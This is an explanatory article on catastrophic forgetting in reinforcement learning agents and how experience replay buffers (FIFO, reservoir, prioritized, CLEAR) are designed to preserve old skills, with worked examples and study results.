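# Experience Replay and Generated Training Samples: How Reinforcement Learning Agents Balance Old and New Learning

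## What is forgetting, and why do reinforcement learning agents do it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving rewards. Two common methods help keep an agent from losing old abilities as it learns new ones. Experience replay means storing the agent's past experiences and training on them again later. The other method is to generate new training samples during training. Both respond to a weakness of neural networks that researchers documented around 1990 in work on human memory.

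### The agent and its training

At each step, an agent is in some state, such as a chess position or the picture on a game screen. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number) and the next state. The state, action, reward and next state together make up a transition. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a probability for each action in each state. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023) sets out the standard goal, which is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now.

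Rewards can come long after the actions that led to them, so many agents learn a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from a given state. A common variant, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s. An agent with a good Q doesn't need to learn a separate policy, because it can choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when high returns followed them.

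For a tiny problem the values fit in a table. Atari screens and Go positions are far too numerous for that, so a neural network computes the values from one set of adjustable numbers, the weights, which serve every state at once. Training compares the network's output on a sample with a target, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the squared error. This is gradient descent. In the agent that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven Atari games from raw pixels, the target for a transition is

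r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the network itself currently estimates it. The update lowers the error on the samples in hand. No term in it refers to any other sample.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the classic demonstration of forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. Within five passes over the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten passes and zero by the fifteenth.

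People also forget old lists when they learn new ones, but slowly. In an earlier experiment on human memory, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned different adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave their network a task closer to this one, it again lost the old pairs abruptly. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a family of related networks, and none of the several modifications he tried solved it. This sharp loss of earlier ability, caused by training on new data, became known as catastrophic forgetting.

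A score of zero on old items can overstate how much a network has forgotten. French describes later experiments in which a network that failed every old item relearned them much faster than it had first learned them, so some trace must have survived in the weights. Other networks did not relearn any faster. Most reinforcement learning studies measure current performance, which does not distinguish between these cases.

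An agent could avoid forgetting by no longer training, but it needs to keep old abilities (stability) while remaining able to learn new ones (plasticity). In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) treat catastrophic forgetting as a failure of stability. They distinguish it from loss of plasticity, in which changes built up through earlier training leave the agent progressively less able to learn. They count a drop in score as a failure of stability only if the lost ability was still useful, so forgetting a bad habit would not qualify.

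### A two-input example

The mechanism shows up in a model with only two weights. Let the prediction for an input be the first weight times its first feature plus the second weight times its second feature. There are two things to learn:

- input A = (1, 0), with target 1
- input B = (1, 1), with target 0

Both weights start at zero, and training begins with A. A's second feature is 0, so only the first weight changes, and training stops at (1, 0), where the prediction for A is exactly 1. The prediction for B is also 1, when it should be 0. Training then continues on B alone. Both of B's features are 1, so every step subtracts the same amount from both weights, until they sum to zero at (0.5, −0.5). The prediction for B is now correct, but the prediction for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

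The weights (1, −1) fit both inputs perfectly, so the model doesn't forget A for lack of capacity. It forgets because training on B alone stops at the first point that fits B, and that point is wrong for A. Alternating between the inputs fixes this. After another round of training on A until it fits and then on B, the prediction for A is 0.75. After one more round it is 0.875. The error halves each time, and the weights converge to (1, −1). Mixing old samples with new ones is enough to find weights that fit both inputs, which is the idea behind replay.

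One line of algebra says how much damage to expect. If η is the step size, a training step on B changes the prediction for A by

−η × (error on B) × (A · B)

where A · B is the overlap between the inputs, the sum of the products of their matching features. Here it is 1. Had B been (0, 1), the overlap would be 0 and no amount of training on B could have disturbed A. In a deep network the relevant overlap lies in the features the network computes internally, and French reports that almost all the early remedies tried to reduce it. They did reduce forgetting. But overlap is also how practice on one input improves the answer to a similar one, and sparser internal codes brought poorer generalization to new examples.

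The order in which a model sees its data affects what it learns, even when the data as a whole stays the same. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a linear regression the same four observations in different orders, and gradient descent produced different fits. Exact Bayesian updating, which carries a full probability distribution over the weights from one observation to the next, gave the same result every time, but it is rarely feasible for a large network. They also found that the small networks in their experiments trained most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, so it would make little sense to try to eliminate it entirely.

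### Why one fixed task is enough

In ordinary supervised learning, the standard way to prevent forgetting is simple: shuffle the dataset. McCloskey and Cohen's network would have had no trouble learning the ones and twos addition facts in random order. A reinforcement learning agent has no finished dataset to shuffle because it produces its data as it goes, and that data is badly ordered for two reasons.

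Consecutive samples resemble each other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent moving right in a game, where the next observation is nearly the same as the last. An agent that trains on each transition as it arrives therefore gets a long run of near-identical inputs, then a long run of different ones, which repeats the A-then-B schedule from the example over and over.

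The policy also changes what the agent sees, even when the rules of the game stay the same. Mnih and colleagues describe an agent that currently estimates moving left to be its best action, so its training samples come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update makes moving right look better, the samples come mostly from the right, and the network trains on them with little to keep its estimates for the left from changing. They warn that this feedback loop can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge.

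Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence that this happens in practice within a single game, in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. Their agent for Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and traps, reached a score of 6,600 and stayed there, even with longer training or a bigger network. They then made a copy of the agent, started it where the original had stalled, and trained it only on what came next. The copy reached 14,500. It had its own weights, so learning the later rooms could not interfere with the original's play in the earlier ones.

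The pattern held across the Atari suite. The copying procedure improved scores in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%, compared with about 3% from doubling the training time and no more than 7.4% from doubling the size of the network. The copy may have had an advantage because it spent every frame beyond the plateau, while the original had to play its way there each time. Fedus and colleagues argue that the original's stored experience already included play from beyond the plateau, so it had met the later rooms but could not learn them without getting worse at the earlier ones. This rules out a simple failure to explore, but not quite the possibility that the copy gained from seeing so much more of the new territory.

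Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment at a time, and recorded its prediction errors on the rest. They held the training targets fixed so that the results weren't affected by the way an agent's targets normally shift with its own estimates. In Pong, training on one segment mostly reduced errors throughout the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments raised the errors on all the others. In Breakout, training on late segments hurt predictions on early ones more than the reverse. The damage therefore depends on the game, and it can be severe in games that researchers had long treated as single tasks. All of these agents were already using replay, which evidently had not solved the problem.

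All of this can happen without a change of task. Forgetting after a change of task is different, closer to McCloskey and Cohen's switch from ones to twos, and is easier to predict. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars practised perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps and then moved on to diagonal bays. Two of the learning algorithms, PPO and Drama, got drastically worse at perpendicular parking as they improved at diagonal parking. A third, SAC, retained the old skill as long as its store of past experience still contained enough perpendicular parking.

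A change of task can also be hard to notice. The coding agent in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained on a pool of software bugs, some of which left the pool during training. Between training steps 350 and 500, its average reward on tasks it had last seen before step 350 fell by 0.10 to 0.12, to about 0.85. The running training score did not show this decline because it covered only the tasks still in the pool. Part of the decline had little to do with fixing bugs. On one set of 1,200 attempts, the number that ended early in malformed or cut-off output rose from 3 to 28.

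Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, call forgetting exogenous when it follows from a sequence of tasks that someone else chose, and endogenous when the agent's own changing policy causes it on a fixed dataset. The distinction matters for the remedy because a designer who switches the task at least knows what the agent should retain. If the policy drifts instead, nothing marks when the agent stopped seeing part of its environment, such as the left-hand side of the screen.

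### On-policy and off-policy learning

If old samples would help, the obvious move is to keep them. Whether an agent can use them depends on its learning rule.

On-policy methods, such as basic policy-gradient methods, learn from data that the current policy produced. They use it to estimate how well that policy's actions turn out, which games played by an older policy don't directly measure. Suppose the old policy turned left at a junction nine times in ten and the current one does so one time in ten. The average return over the stored games then reflects the old policy. Each stored action can be reweighted by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, here one ninth for a left turn and nine for a right turn, but a few samples with large weights can then dominate the estimate.

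Off-policy methods can learn from data generated by a different or older policy. The standard example is Q-learning, which Mnih and colleagues used. Its target uses the reward and next state recorded in the transition, then assumes the agent takes the best next action by current estimates, regardless of what it actually did next. A transition recorded a million steps ago is still an accurate record of the next state and reward that followed an action, provided the environment hasn't changed. Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because, with replay, the weights being trained differ from those that produced the sample.

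*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, lists off-policy learning as one of the three ingredients of the "deadly triad", a combination that can make value estimates diverge. The other two are a function approximator, such as a neural network, and targets built from the agent's own estimates. Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer has all three. It worked well on Atari, but there is no general guarantee that it will work.

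### Storing samples and generating them

Experience replay stores each transition in a replay buffer and trains the agent on random samples from it. Random sampling breaks up runs of near-identical transitions and mixes data from many past policies, so if the agent suddenly starts moving right, its training data still includes experience from the left. Each transition can also be used in many updates, which matters when experience is hard to collect. But the buffer has a limited size, and the agent can still forget what it learned from transitions that are no longer stored.

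Dynamic sample generation uses the current agent, a search or a learned model to produce samples during training. Self-play, in which an agent plays against itself or its earlier versions, is the best-known form. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned its value function on-policy from games against itself and reached a superhuman standard. Early attempts to use the same approach in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Another form trains a second network to imitate past data and mixes its output with new data. Meinert and colleagues observe that this replaces storing examples with building and running a generator. It protects against forgetting only to the extent that the generator imitates the past data well.

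An agent with an endless supply of new samples can still need old ones, because the new samples reflect its current behavior. The agent that now always moves right can generate a million more transitions, and nearly all of them will come from the right. A self-play program that has given up an opening produces no more games with that opening, so its new games won't show that it has forgotten how to respond to it. Shen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an updated language model can no longer produce a correct answer to a problem. Further sampling will not bring the answer back, because recovery would have to start from a correct sample. Generated data covers old situations only if the designer arranges for it, for example by keeping earlier versions of the agent as opponents or by starting new games from old positions.

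## How does a replay buffer decide what to keep and what to repeat?

Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in 1992. It breaks up runs of similar samples and lets an agent learn from a rare event more than once, as Schaul and colleagues point out in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). According to Isele and Cosgun in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018), Lin's purpose was to speed up training. A buffer that does this well may be bad at protecting old abilities, or the reverse.

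Using a replay buffer involves two separate choices: which transitions to keep once the buffer is full, and which of the stored transitions to train on next. *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) calls these retention and sampling. Sampling depends on what the agent can learn most from now, while retention depends on what it will need later. Retention mistakes are permanent because a discarded transition can't be recovered.

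### The DQN training loop

The agent that brought replay into wide use made the simplest choice in both cases. It overwrote the oldest transition and sampled the rest uniformly at random. This was the deep Q-network, or DQN, the Q-learning agent that Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2013. A 2015 version played 49 games with a single set of settings. Its network takes in the last four frames of the game and outputs one value for each of 18 joystick and button positions. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, sets out the training loop:

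1. **Act.** Usually take the action with the highest estimated value. With a small probability, take a random one instead, to keep exploring.
2. **Store.** Put the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer.
3. **Sample.** Draw a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
4. **Compute the target.** For each transition in the batch, the target is y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; w⁻). If the game ended at that step, the target is just r.
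5. **Update.** Change the weights a little to reduce the loss.

The loss for one transition is the squared difference between the target and the current estimate:

L(w) = (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w))²

Here w stands for the weights being trained and w⁻ for the target network, an older copy of them that the agent refreshes at fixed intervals. Without the copy, every update to w would also change the target. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the target network's estimate for the best next action is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the current estimate is 5, the error is 0.95, and the update raises the estimate slightly.

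The agent computes a new target each time it draws a transition from the buffer, instead of storing targets there. It uses the recorded reward and next state, along with the latest copy of the target network. An old transition's target can therefore be very different from the one the agent first trained on.

### Scores with and without replay

DQN's developers tested replay by switching it off. They trained agents for 10 million frames on five games, with and without replay and with and without a separate target network. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, gives the scores:

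| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay raised the score in every game, whether or not the agent had a target network. For agents with a target network, replay multiplied the score by anywhere from 2.6 in River Raid to about 30 in Breakout. Seaquest is the only game in which a target network alone did better than replay alone.

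Brunskill also compares these agents with a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and notes that the deep network sometimes did worse. The linear model scored 62 in Enduro and 2,345 in River Raid, while the plain deep network scored 29 and 1,453. But the linear model had both replay and a target network, and the deep network had neither. With these two additions, a much weaker model could beat a stronger one, so the comparison reflects the training method at least as much as the network.

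The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from less forgetting. Turning off replay puts the samples back in their original order, stops the agent from reusing them, and removes old experience from training, all at once. The scores are also each agent's best from its periodic evaluations, so an agent that learned to play well and then forgot how would keep its high score.

### How often the agent repeats each transition

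The 2015 agent drew a batch of 32 transitions after every four actions. That makes eight draws for each new transition. In a full buffer with capacity N, a transition stays for N steps before a new one overwrites it. During that time the agent performs N/4 updates of 32 draws each, and each draw has a 1/N chance of picking this particular transition:

(N/4) × 32 × (1/N) = 8

A bigger buffer spreads the same eight repeats of each experience over a longer period. The agent returns to a given transition about once every 1,250 steps with a capacity of 10,000, and about once every 125,000 steps with a capacity of one million. The larger buffer also lets the agent replay much older experience.

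The average is eight draws, but the number varies by chance, and about one transition in 3,000 leaves the buffer without the agent ever having trained on it. Transitions from the start of training are drawn more often because the buffer holds fewer others at that point. One that arrives when the buffer is a tenth full is drawn about 19 times on average.

This figure of 8 sampled transitions per new transition is one way to express the replay ratio, the amount of training per unit of new experience. The same schedule has a ratio of 0.25 when counted in updates per new transition. De Bruin and colleagues also aimed for eight replays per transition in their main experiments, following Schaul and colleagues.

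### What FIFO loses after a task switch

DQN overwrites the oldest transition in its replay buffer, which makes the buffer first-in, first-out (FIFO). This takes little computation, since the program only has to advance a pointer by one, and it keeps the data close to the agent's current behavior. The drawback is that the buffer keeps nothing past a fixed age.

Suppose the buffer is full of transitions from task A when the agent moves to task B. Each step adds one transition from B and deletes one from A. After t steps, the share left from A is

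1 − t/N

until it reaches zero at t = N. With a capacity of one million, three quarters of the buffer still comes from A after 250,000 steps, so an average batch of 32 has 24 samples from A. After a million steps there are none. Over the whole changeover, half of all the samples the agent draws come from A, which is a lot of practice. It just stops, however long the agent goes on training on B.

The same thing can happen on a single task if the agent stops visiting part of its environment.

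Isele and Cosgun looked for a rule that works within a fixed capacity and doesn't require anyone to signal when the task changes. They reject two alternatives: keeping everything, and keeping a separate buffer for each task when the designer knows the task has changed. With either one, storage would grow without limit for an agent that goes on learning new tasks throughout its life.

### Reservoir sampling

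Reservoir sampling discards transitions at random. The first N transitions fill the buffer. After that, when transition number i arrives, the agent stores it with probability N/i. If it does, the new transition replaces a stored one chosen at random.

The result is that after n transitions, each of them has the same probability, N/n, of being in the buffer. This is easy to check one step at a time. Suppose it holds after i − 1 transitions, so each has probability N/(i − 1) of being present. When number i arrives, the chance that it displaces a particular stored transition is

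(N/i) × (1/N) = 1/i

so a stored transition survives with probability (i − 1)/i. Its overall chance of still being in the buffer is

N/(i − 1) × (i − 1)/i = N/i

which is also the probability that the agent stored the new one. The rule holds when the buffer first fills, since all N transitions are then certain to be in it, and so it holds at every later step.

Isele and Cosgun get the same result in another way. They give each transition a random number when it arrives and keep those with the highest numbers. A transition's age has no effect on its number, so the buffer is equally likely to keep old and new transitions.

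Now take two tasks of one million steps each and a buffer of 100,000 transitions. The table gives the expected share of the buffer that comes from the first task as the agent trains on the second:

| Steps into the second task | FIFO | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 91% |
| 500,000 | 0% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 50% |

At the end, the reservoir holds 50,000 transitions from each task, give or take a few hundred. The FIFO buffer has held no transitions from the first task for 900,000 steps.

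But the reservoir adds data from the new task slowly. After 100,000 steps of that task, only about three samples in a batch of 32 come from it, compared with all 32 from the FIFO buffer. The reservoir also stores a shrinking share of new transitions. By the end of the second task, it stores only one in 20, and the agent never trains on the rest. At eight draws per step, a transition that stays in the buffer from step 100,000 to step 2,000,000 is repeated about 150 times. The average over all transitions is still about eight, but a few transitions account for most of the repeats.

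### Prioritized replay

Uniform sampling spends as much effort on transitions the agent already predicts well as on those it gets badly wrong. Prioritized replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced, favors the ones with large errors. Its measure is the temporal difference error, the gap between target and estimate that DQN squares in its loss:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w)

One version sorts the stored transitions by the size of δ, ignoring its sign, so that the largest error has rank 1. The probability of drawing transition i is then

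P(i) = (1/rank(i))^α / Σⱼ (1/rank(j))^α

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole buffer and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α controls how strong the preference is. At α = 0, every transition is equally likely. Schaul and colleagues proposed α = 0.7 for this version, which in a buffer of four transitions gives probabilities of about 41%, 25%, 19% and 15%. Another version uses the size of the error in place of 1/rank.

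Recomputing every error after every update would be far too slow, so the agent uses the error from the last time it trained on each transition. It treats a transition it has never trained on as having an infinite error, so new experience is soon replayed. If the agent learned a transition well and has since forgotten it, the buffer still lists the old, small error until the agent happens to draw that transition again.

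Favoring large errors also creates a bias. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its true average value is 1. Even when the agent's estimate is right, the rare reward produces an error of 9, while the usual outcome produces an error of 1. Prioritized replay therefore repeats the rare reward too often. If that reward made up 30% of the samples for this action, the estimate would drift up towards 3.

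Importance weights correct for this. The agent multiplies the update from transition i by

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. Transitions that the agent draws more often than it would under uniform sampling get a weight below 1, and the others get a weight above 1. At β = 1 the correction is complete. In the example, the payoff appears three times as often as it should, so its updates count for a third as much. The other outcomes appear 70% of the time instead of 90%, so theirs count for 9/7 as much. The weighted average is 1 again. At β = 0 there is no correction, and de Bruin and colleagues followed Schaul and colleagues in raising β gradually, from 0.5 at the start of training to 1 at the end.

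These weights don't correct for the fact that an older policy chose the stored actions. De Bruin and colleagues point out that their Q-learning-style updates don't need that correction. The samples must still reflect how often each reward and next state actually follows an action.

In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, a DQN agent with prioritized replay learned faster than one with uniform replay and did better in 41 of 49 Atari games. But prioritized sampling only changes how often the agent revisits experiences in the buffer, so it can't recover any that the retention rule has discarded.

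### Four ways to choose long-term memories

A buffer can use large errors to choose what to keep as well as what to repeat. Isele and Cosgun tested this rule and three alternatives. They gave a DQN agent a long-term memory and a small FIFO buffer, and trained it on samples from both. The FIFO buffer let the agent always train on its newest experience. Without it, the results were acceptable but not as good. CLEAR, a later method, also combines new and replayed experience.

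They compared four rules for filling the long-term memory:

- **Surprise** keeps the transitions with the largest temporal difference errors.
- **Reward** keeps those with the largest returns, whether positive or negative.
- **Distribution matching** is reservoir sampling, so the memory resembles a random sample of everything the agent has experienced.
- **Coverage** spreads the memory over as many different situations as possible. It counts how many stored transitions lie within a set distance of each one and replaces those with the most neighbors.

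The main test used a driving simulator in which a car had to get through an intersection without a collision and before time ran out. The car could only go or wait. The five tasks were turning right, turning left, turning left across two lanes, going straight ahead, and crossing a six-lane road. The agent trained on 10,000 transitions from each task in turn. Isele and Cosgun measured its success rate on all five tasks throughout training, using 100 test drives for each measurement and three training runs per method.

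With an unlimited buffer, the agent forgot little and did better than separate networks each trained on a single task for the same number of steps. With a FIFO buffer of 1,000 transitions, it forgot earlier tasks. Its success on the three single-lane tasks fell when it started on the six-lane road, and training on right turns hurt the others.

Selecting experiences by surprise or reward did not prevent this. Distribution matching and coverage both did, and they performed nearly as well as the unlimited buffer. Distribution matching was slightly better and more stable than coverage.

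Isele and Cosgun argue that selecting by surprise fails because large errors mark what the agent has not learned. These transitions help it improve, but a memory full of them contains little of what the agent already does well, which is what it needs to preserve. Keeping the transitions with the smallest errors did not work well either. The reward rule stores rewarded moments but few of the steps that led up to them, so the agent can't learn which earlier actions produced the reward.

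Distribution matching also has a weakness, because it gives each task space in proportion to how long the agent spent on it. In another experiment, the agent trained on right turns for 2,000 transitions and then on the six-lane road for 25,000. Under distribution matching, right turns would get about 74 of every 1,000 places in memory. The agent did equally well on the six-lane road under both rules, but it kept more of its skill at right turns under coverage. A random sample of past experience may contain too little of a task that is brief but important, as a rare emergency might be.

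Two further tests gave broadly similar results. In a grid of four rooms, where each task put the goal in a different room, an agent without long-term memory lost its earlier skills almost immediately. Distribution matching preserved those skills best, and it also performed best when a network learned to recognize handwritten digits two at a time. Surprise did fairly well on the digits, but coverage did worse than usual, probably because it's hard to define a useful distance between images.

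The evidence for distribution matching is consistent across these tests, but the tests are small. The driving comparison used three runs per method and one order of tasks, which Isele and Cosgun picked because it produced forgetting. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether a rule can prevent forgetting, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent would need one.

### Matching the rule to the problem

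On a single task, the best rule can depend on seemingly minor details. De Bruin and colleagues studied two simulated control problems. In one, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth until it stands upright. In the other, four electromagnets move a steel ball to a set point on a track. Both problems have two state variables, position and velocity. The agents learned with DDPG, an off-policy method that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value.

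They first compared two strategies. One kept only the latest 10,000 transitions (50 episodes) and sampled them uniformly. The other kept everything and used prioritized sampling. On the pendulum, keeping everything was far better and reliably led to a nearly optimal policy. On the magnets, the small buffer of recent transitions worked better.

The pendulum runs show forgetting on a fixed task. In one run with the small buffer, the agent could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 episodes, though it preferred one of them. Over the next few hundred episodes, it explored less and less, as scheduled, and the buffer filled with swings in the preferred direction. By episode 390, the agent could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way. Its preference then flipped several times. Each flip took it into states the critic had not trained on for a long time, and by episode 507 it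 could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

In the magnet task, by contrast, the force on the ball changes sharply with its position, so the networks have to be very accurate in the places the ball actually goes. Fitting all the old data as well seems to make this harder. A shortage of network capacity doesn't fully explain the problem. When De Bruin and colleagues trained networks with more than 40 times as many weights on the full history, they still did worse than small networks trained on recent data.

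To test whether variety in the data made the difference, they altered some of the transitions before storing them in the buffer. They replaced the state or the action with a random one and used the simulator to compute the correct reward and next state. On the pendulum task, this made learning much more stable, especially with small buffers. On the magnet task, random states made performance significantly worse, although a modest share of random actions helped a little.

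They then tested more retention rules, each with uniform and with prioritized sampling, over 50 runs. Which transitions the agent kept mattered more than how it sampled them. On the pendulum, a reservoir of 10,000 transitions worked as well as storing everything, and prioritized sampling mainly sped up learning. On the magnets, prioritized sampling sped up learning only when the buffer held recent experience.

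Even for the magnets, the ranking changed with the control rate. FIFO was the best retention rule when the controller acted 50 times a second, but the worst at 200. At the higher rate, the same 10,000 transitions covered a quarter as much time, and each action had less effect on the outcome. Keeping everything worked well at that rate. A reservoir was the next best option, followed closely by a rule that favored transitions from moments when the agent was exploring most strongly. That rule is meant to preserve early experiments that would be risky to repeat, since exploration can damage a real robot.

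Prioritized sampling did consistently worse than uniform sampling when de Bruin and colleagues added random noise to the sensors and motors. Some transitions had large temporal difference errors only because the measurements were wrong, and the agent drew these transitions more often.

Importance weights helped less than the theory suggests. In the noisy tests, they improved results significantly only where prioritized sampling without them had done worse than uniform sampling. The weights cancel the harmful repetition of unlikely outcomes that prioritizing causes, but they also cancel the extra practice it gives in rarely visited states, which the pendulum agent needed.

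De Bruin and colleagues also tested retention rules on six simulated robots, with no noise and a constant amount of exploration throughout training. The choice of rule made less difference, and keeping the transitions with the largest errors gave the best or nearly the best peak performance on all six. The apparent conflict with Isele and Cosgun's findings comes from differences in the tasks and the scoring. Each robot had one task and kept exploring, so it could often collect discarded transitions again. The robots were also scored on peak performance, which doesn't fall if the agent later forgets. Isele and Cosgun's driving agent couldn't revisit an old task, and its score depended on remembering it.

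In the driving agent's situation, an error-based rule can undo the critic's progress. Once the critic predicts a region well, the errors there become small and the buffer discards those transitions. If the predictions later get worse, the buffer no longer has the samples that could correct them.

De Bruin and colleagues recommend starting with a buffer that keeps as much as possible, since this tends to make learning more stable, and shrinking it only if the agent learns well from much less data. If the buffer must discard experiences, FIFO suits problems that need precision in the states the agent currently visits. It is risky when exploration declines over time or when several different policies work equally well, as with the two directions of the pendulum. A reservoir is safer in those cases, provided it isn't too small to represent the current policy. Temporal difference errors are better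 used for sampling, where they can speed up learning, while a steadier rule, such as age or random selection, determines what stays in the buffer.

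## Does replay stop forgetting when the task changes?

Replay can prevent most forgetting after a change of task if the buffer still holds enough data from the old task. However, replaying old data can leave too little training on the new task, and an agent can lose an old skill even while it trains on data from it. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) provided much of the early evidence with a method called CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay).

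### How CLEAR uses old experience

CLEAR learns a policy, π, and a value function, V. Several copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. Half of each training batch is new experience, so the agent learns the current task quickly. The other half comes from a replay buffer, which uses reservoir sampling once full. CLEAR works without a signal that the task has changed.

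An older policy, μ, chose the actions in the buffer. To learn from them, CLEAR uses V-trace, an existing algorithm designed to correct for the short delay between the copies' play and the learner's updates. V-trace computes a target for the value of state hₛ from the next n steps:

vₛ = V(hₛ) + Σ γ^(t−s) · (cₛ · … · cₜ₋₁) · δₜ

δₜ = ρₜ · (rₜ + γ · V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ))

The sum runs over those n steps, starting at t = s, where the product of c's is 1. Each δ is a temporal difference error scaled by a weight, ρ, for its own step. Both ρ and c are the ratio π(a|h) / μ(a|h), the current probability of the stored action divided by its old probability, up to a fixed cap. The c's control how much a later error affects earlier states, so if the current policy would rarely have followed the stored path, errors further along it have little effect on those states.

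The caps keep a few rare actions from dominating the estimate, but they add some bias. At the junction from earlier, the old policy turned left nine times in ten and the current one does so one time in ten. A cap of 1 lowers the right turn's weight from nine to one and leaves the left turn's at one ninth. Left turns then contribute 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and right turns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent estimates the value of a policy that turns each way half the time. That policy falls between the old one and the current one. The correction works best when π and μ are similar.

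CLEAR applies three standard losses to both new and replayed experience:

- The **policy loss**, −ρₛ · log π(aₛ|hₛ) · (rₛ + γvₛ₊₁ − V(hₛ)), makes an action more probable if it turned out better than V predicted.
- The **value loss**, (V(hₛ) − vₛ)², moves the value estimate toward the V-trace target.
- The **entropy loss**, Σ π(a|h) · log π(a|h), keeps the policy from settling on one action too early.

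It adds two cloning losses for replayed experience only. These losses use the network's outputs from when the experience was collected, which the buffer stores along with each observation, action and reward.

- The **policy cloning loss**, Σ μ(a|h) · log(μ(a|h) / π(a|h)), holds the agent's behavior in old situations near what it was.
- The **value cloning loss**, (V(h) − V_old(h))², does the same for the value estimates, which the policy loss uses to judge actions.

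The policy cloning loss is zero when the two policies are identical. At the junction, it is about 0.37 if both turns are equally likely under the current policy, and 1.76 if the old probabilities are swapped. It grows without limit as the current probability of an action that was possible under the old policy approaches zero. Keeping π near μ also keeps the V-trace ratios near 1, which makes the correction less noisy.

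Cloning can also preserve mistakes, because some of the stored outputs date from when the agent was still bad at the task. Rolnick and colleagues keep the cloning weights small, at 0.01 for the policy and 0.005 for the value, compared with 1 and 0.5 for the main policy and value losses. They also argue that better policies make up a growing share of the buffer as training continues. They warn that holding on to old behavior could hurt if a task's available actions changed.

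### Separate, simultaneous and sequential training

Rolnick and colleagues measured how much forgetting there was to prevent, using three tasks from DMLab, a set of 3D environments. The tasks were finding objects, collecting objects in rooms, and solving a puzzle with keys and doors. The team trained a separate network on each task, one network on all three at once, and one network on the three tasks in turn, repeating the cycle. Each task got the same total amount of experience in all three setups.

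Training one network on all the tasks at once worked slightly better than training three separate networks, so the tasks did not conflict. When the network trained on the tasks in turn, its performance on each one fell as soon as the next started, which means the order of the data caused the drop.

The table gives the average reward over all of training for three runs of each method. Both slow learning and forgetting lower this average.

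| Training method | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In turn, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In turn, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR, 75% new data | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| CLEAR, replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
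| CLEAR, buffer of 50 million | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
| CLEAR, buffer of 5 million | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

Replay without the cloning losses closed 59% to 74% of the gap between training on the tasks in turn and training on all of them at once. Adding the cloning losses, which gives the full CLEAR method, raised this to 75% to 93%. Most of the benefit therefore came from replay itself, and cloning helped least in the object-collecting task. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that CLEAR virtually eliminates forgetting, which fits the results on the first task better than those on the other two.

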